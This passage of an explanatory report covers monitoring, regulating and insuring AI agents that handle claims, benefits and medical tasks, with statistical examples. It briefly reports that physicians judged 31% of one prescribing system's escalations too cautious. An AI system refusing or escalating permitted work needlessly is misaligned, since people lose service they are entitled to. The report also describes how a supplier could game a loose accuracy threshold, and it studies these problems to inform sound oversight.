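An insurer that receives 4,000 claims a week and checks one in 20 has a weekly sample of 200. If the normal error rate is 2%, it finds about four errors in a typical week. The error rate in a sample varies by chance, and the standard deviation measures how much. The insurer's limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate, which is 2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about 5%, so it acts if it finds ten or more errors in a week.

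| Illustration: true error rate | Errors expected in 200 claims | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 4 | 0.7% |
| 4% | 8 | 28% |
| 8% | 16 | 96% |

False alarms occur about once every two and a half years. If the error rate jumps to 8%, the insurer will almost certainly know within a week. But if it only doubles to 4%, which is still above the insurer's limit for the task, the alarm takes an average of three and a half weeks. By then the agent will have made about 285 extra errors, which would cost about £57,000 at £200 each.

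The insurer could check more claims or act on fewer errors. If it acted at seven errors, it would have a 69% chance of noticing a doubled error rate in the first week, but it would also get a false alarm about every nine weeks. That may be acceptable if the first response to an alarm takes little work, such as having experts read another 200 claims before anyone stops the agent.

Reviewers miss some errors, so the normal rate should be the one they usually report, not the agent's true rate. The rule still works if they always miss about the same share. If they grow tired and miss more, the chart will show a false improvement, which is another reason to keep planting errors in their queue. The organisation should act on a severe error immediately, without waiting for the weekly count.

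#### When the supplier changes the model

An insurer shouldn't rely on monitoring to find out what a new model does, because the model's mistakes would affect customers before the insurer noticed them. The insurer should ask its supplier for notice of changes and for the option of staying on the old version while it tests the new one.

The test should compare the versions case by case. Suppose each gets ten of 500 test claims wrong, but the new version corrects eight of the old mistakes and makes eight new ones. The error rates are the same, but the insurer's knowledge of where its agent fails is mostly out of date. A rule that sends handwritten receipts to staff may now be unnecessary, and nobody has yet written the rule that the new version needs. If the new version passes the test, it should run in shadow for a short period and then take a small share of live claims while the old version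 handles the rest.

A change also resets the count of successful cases. If Nolla replaced its model after 400 of 500 patients, only the last 100 would be direct evidence about the new model. A perfect record on those 100 would put its error rate below 3%, rather than the 0.6% that a perfect record on all 500 would support.

Even a small adjustment can matter. After physicians judged 31% of Doctronic's escalations too cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This could save physicians a lot of time, but the 91% agreement rate was measured on the more cautious system. The additional approvals would be renewals that the system previously escalated as doubtful, so they should have a first phase of their own.

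TechTarget reports that the health policy researcher Michelle Mello has warned that a vendor may change an AI system significantly after an organisation adopts it, without the scrutiny the system received at first. Nolla's agreement with Utah partly guards against this by requiring all the parties to sign any change to the proposal. Whether a new model counts as such a change depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one.

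### Surveys of failures and withdrawals

Surveys from 2026 suggest that organisations often have to withdraw agents after releasing them. Sinch, which sells software that companies use to message and call their customers, found that 74% of organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent. Among those with the best governance, the figure was 81%. BSI, the British standards body, found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure. BSI sells audits and certification, and both Sinch and BSI stand to gain if managers conclude that AI needs more careful control.

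Percentages like these depend heavily on the question asked. "Failure" can mean one wrong answer that a customer noticed or a system that paid thousands of claims twice. A firm that switched an agent off for an afternoon and one that abandoned it for good can both say they withdrew it. The BSI and Sinch figures are close, but they measure different things, so the similarity doesn't make either more credible.

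In survey figures published by VentureBeat, a technology news site, the share of firms reporting failures and withdrawals of agents fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Agents are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. If the survey asked whether a firm had ever had such a problem, the true share could hardly fall at all, because past failures would still count. The drop more likely reflects a change in who answered or in how the question was worded.

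The gap between 74% and 81% in Sinch's survey is surprising, because one would expect better-governed firms to have fewer failures. One explanation is that they are better at detecting faults. A firm that samples its agent's work every week will find problems that other firms miss, and will withdraw agents that those firms would leave running.

But better-governed firms may use more agents. If each agent has a 30% chance of being withdrawn at some point, a firm with four agents has a 76% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a firm with five has an 83% chance. One extra agent would be enough to explain the whole gap. Some firms may also have tightened their governance because they had withdrawn an agent.

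A high withdrawal rate alone therefore shows neither that agents are failing nor that firms are good at catching failures. It would help to know what share of agents firms withdrew, how long each fault had lasted and how many customers it had affected. In the earlier example of an agent that misread an exclusion, a test on the first day left the insurer with two wrong decisions to correct, and a quarterly audit left it with 120. If the insurer then withdrew the agent, a survey would count one withdrawal in either case.

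## What regulators, auditors and insurers ask for

An insurer that trusts its own tests may still have to convince a supervisor, an auditor or the company that insures it against mistakes. The evidence and checks that justify trusting an agent with a task are usually called assurance. Most rules on assurance require a firm to measure its agent's errors and keep them within a limit that the firm chooses.

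### Banks

Banking has the oldest formal rules for checking models. In 2011 American regulators published guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical models that banks use for jobs like predicting which borrowers will default. They replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes three main checks. Before a bank first uses a model, experts normally validate it by examining its design and testing it to find its limits. These experts should be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers or markets change.

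A claims agent could go through the same checks, but outcomes analysis would be harder. A borrower eventually repays or doesn't, so the bank learns whether its prediction was right. An insurer may never find out that it wrongly refused a claim.

The guidance contains no accuracy figure and refers only to the bank's own "established performance thresholds". The regulators wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and they promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

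In a footnote, the guidance leaves out agents and generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out ordinary rule-based software. If a bank ran the redesigned claims workflow, the guidance would not cover the language model that interprets exclusions or the code that sends the payment, but it would cover an older statistical model that scored the same claims for fraud.

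American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers have to settle most questions about agents themselves. The footnote tells them to choose suitable controls through their usual risk management. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the regulators left agents out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, not because agents need no controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies behind the guidance, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

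In the meantime, a bank loses little by applying the three checks to its agents anyway, because they mostly test what a model does rather than how it works. The regulators recommend validating models from outside suppliers even when the supplier keeps the code secret. A bank can validate an agent in the same way, by testing it on the bank's own cases.

### Singapore's wider rules

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), took the opposite approach and already addressed agents in its draft guidelines of November 2025 (Ang and Samynathan, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). The final version, issued on 7 October 2026, applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reported that firms should meet the first set of expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. The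 first set covers oversight and risk management, and the second covers controls over an AI system from development to retirement (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

MAS leaves the error limit to the firm and expects its board and senior managers to decide how much AI risk to accept. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can tailor their approach to their own risks. The draft guidelines asked for testing in proportion to how much a failure would matter, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, adds that the draft called for independent review before release and monitoring afterwards. These checks are close to the American ones but cover a bank's agents as well as its credit models.

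MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents, so more detailed rules may follow. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms on governing agents' actions while they run. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises it.

Singapore also has a voluntary framework for agents in any industry, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to divide responsibility for an agent among their teams and to consider asking suppliers for performance guarantees, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Under the framework, an organisation should reconsider whether the agent is within its risk tolerance if the contract leaves gaps.

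A guarantee of "99% accuracy" means little unless the contract states the task, the agent's version, the number of cases and who decides which answers are right. The remedy for missing the target matters just as much. In the earlier illustration, a changed form made an agent misread 10,000 claims at a cost of £200 each. If the supplier had promised to refund its fee of £0.50 a claim in any month when the agent missed its target, the insurer would have got back £5,000 of its £2 million loss.

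### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. A bank that builds its own agent for a high-risk use is also a provider.

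The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, treats choosing an accuracy threshold as a matter of judgement in context, unlike yes-or-no questions.

A single declared accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 benefit applications, 900 of them from eligible people. One agent's only mistakes are refusing 30 eligible people, while the other's only mistakes are paying 30 ineligible people. Both providers could declare 97% accuracy, so a benefits office should ask for the rate of each kind of error.

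#### Which uses are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex that covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives four uses under essential services:

- deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care
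- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for dispatch

Laura's claim for spoiled food is clearly outside all of these uses. More surprisingly, the European Commission's *Essential Services* places the handling of health-insurance claims outside the third use, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from deciding whom to insure and at what price. A system that assesses applications for public unemployment benefit is high-risk, even if it only advises a case handler. An agent could therefore refuse a private patient's claim for a €5,000 hospital bill without falling under this part of the Act, but one that recommended stopping a small public benefit would be high-risk.

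A modest change to a tool can move it into the high-risk category. The Commission exempts a chatbot that gives a case handler facts about an applicant, such as age, if the handler has to review them. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about whether the applicant should receive care benefits is high-risk. A public body that upgrades its fact-finding chatbot to answer such questions also takes on the accuracy duties.

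#### Why the duties are late

None of these accuracy duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Under a separate rule, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 if they are already in use, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

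CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without such standards, each provider has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance, and assessors struggle to compare one provider's evidence with another's.

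The European standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy. Work on that part began on 4 August 2026, two days after the duties were originally due to start. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set an error limit for a bank or benefits office.

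### Hospitals

The rules for a hospital's AI depend on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer seek approval in advance for planned changes to the AI. The manufacturer proposes the tests that each new version must pass and the results that would count as a pass, and the FDA reviews them.

Most administrative agents, such as the one that prepares insurance approval requests, are not medical devices. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to check that a tool works in their own setting and to keep monitoring it, but leaves them to decide how many errors are acceptable.

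Some exemptions rest on the assumption that staff will catch mistakes. The European Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a decision on health-care benefits, because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. The exemption protects patients only if handlers do that review. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, most of the physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, even though they had far less to read than a case handler does.

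### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a firm, an auditor checks that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. An insurer whose agent gets 10% of claims wrong can hold the same certificate as one whose agent gets 1% wrong, if both measure their errors, keep them within limits they can justify and document what they do.

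The certificate is still useful to a buyer. A supplier that records every change to its agent is more likely to warn customers about a new model and to find the cause when something breaks. But the buyer should check which parts of the business the certificate covers, because it may leave out the team that makes the agent.

Europe has published a similar standard for companies that must comply with the AI Act. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, lists the quality-management standard EN 18286 as published in 2026 and standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development. As adamleonsmith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Act is a product safety law, and quality in this standard means compliance with the whole Act. Providers therefore have a finished standard for managing their work, but not yet one for measuring the accuracy of their AI systems.

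Testing the agent itself provides more direct evidence. AIUC-1, a standard for agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a review of the supplier's controls with technical tests, which the supplier must repeat at least every three months. The tests check for faults such as invented answers and unsafe use of tools. They can reveal a dangerous agent that a review of documents would miss, but they don't use the buyer's own cases, so an agent could pass and still misread an exclusion in one insurer's policy.

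A buyer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that such reports include confidence intervals and show how much results vary between runs. They also want logs that record each tool an agent used and what the agent entered into it, so that an investigator can reconstruct how a mistake happened.

Regulators, auditors and insurers favour assurance cases, which link each claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, an insurer might state that its agent never pays on a lapsed policy. The evidence could be the code that checks policy dates, the results of 50 test claims on lapsed policies, and a comparison of last month's payments with the policy records. An auditor can challenge each piece of evidence separately, and the insurer can see which pieces it has to redo when the supplier changes the model.

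### Insurance

A firm may have to pay for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's, and its existing insurance may not cover them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm arising from generative AI to general liability policies. American Banker's article on unanswered questions cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The report found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth is weak evidence about agents' errors, because few people used generative AI in 2021 and some of the lawsuits may concern other issues, such as copyright.

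Insurers have good reason to be wary, because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, and each has a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the chance that five or more firms claim in the same year is about 0.3%. If all 100 use the same model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing £100 million that year. The average cost is £1 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second.

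Some insurers now offer cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, the insurer needs test results that show what performance to expect.

Better tests can make cover cheaper. Suppose an agent will handle 20,000 claims a year, and each error costs £200.

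| Illustration: test result | Range for the true error rate (95% confidence) | Range for yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 300 cases | 0.2% to 2.9% | £8,000 to £116,000 |
| 30 errors in 3,000 cases | 0.7% to 1.4% | £27,000 to £57,000 |

The best estimate is £40,000 either way, but an insurer that has seen only the smaller test would probably charge more to allow for the uncertainty. It would also want to know whether the tested version is the one in use, what limits apply to payments, and how quickly the firm would notice a fault.

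Few firms should insure against routine errors. A firm that expects to lose £40,000 a year would have to pay more than that in premiums, because the insurer has its own costs. Cover makes more sense for rare, large losses. In the earlier illustration, one error in 1,000 cost £100,000, and a firm had about a 31% chance of at least one such loss over 10,000 cases. If the firm paid the first £10,000 of each loss, the insurer would pay out an average of £33,750 over those cases. A small firm might pay £45,000 for this cover, while a large bank would save money on average by going without it.

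### Whether regulators should set a number

None of these requirements gives a maximum error rate for agents in general.

| Requirement | Does it cover agents? | What it asks for | Who chooses the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | No | Validation, outcomes analysis and monitoring | The bank |
| Singapore's guidelines for finance | Yes | Oversight and controls in proportion to risk | The firm |
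| Singapore's framework for agents | Yes | Clear responsibilities and adequate contracts | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | For high-risk uses | "Appropriate" accuracy, with declared figures | The provider, whose choice authorities can question |
| FDA approval of planned changes | For medical devices | Tests and pass marks set in advance | The manufacturer, with FDA review |
| Joint Commission guidance | Yes | Local checks and monitoring | The hospital |
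| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | A process for managing AI | The organisation |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Controls and repeated tests | No single figure for all agents |
| Insurance for AI errors | Yes | Evidence of expected performance | The insurer and its customer, by contract |

The best argument for an official limit is that firms tend to leave out harm to other people when they set their own. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs an insurer £50 in complaints and rework, and the customer £400. With the earlier figures of £5.50 saved per claim and a 1% error rate among staff, the insurer's break-even limit is 12%. Counting the customer's loss as well would lower it to 2.2%. A regulator could impose the lower figure on all insurers, so that careful insurers didn't lose business to careless ones. An official figure would also help small hospitals that have nobody to work out their own.

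But one limit can't suit every task. A 2% limit would be far too strict for the earlier task where an error costs £20, and too lax for the one where it costs £5,000. Bisconti and Galisai make the same point about standards that apply to every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable when moderating online content would be unacceptable when diagnosing patients.

A supplier could also game a badly written limit. Suppose a regulator accepts any agent that makes at most two errors in 100 test cases. An agent with a true error rate of 4%, twice the intended limit, has a 23% chance of passing. If the supplier tests five equally bad versions on separate sets of cases and submits the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the sample size, choose the cases and require suppliers to report every attempt.

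Bisconti and Galisai propose a compromise in which general standards define how to test and each sector sets its own thresholds. For AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, a standard could require the system to detect a minimum share of people with a disease and clear a minimum share of those without it. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for harm. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes adjusting the Act's requirements to how severe and uncertain the possible harm is.

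Official numerical limits make most sense for narrow tasks that many organisations do in the same way, especially when the person harmed has little power to complain. Utah's 95% agreement condition for acne prescriptions shows that a regulator can set one for a single service. Wrongful refusals of a particular public benefit would be another good candidate. For more varied work, a supervisor could require each firm to write down its limit and its reasons before testing, then report the result with the number of cases tested. The supervisor could then question an insurer whose limit allowed five times as many wrong refusals as its competitors' limits.
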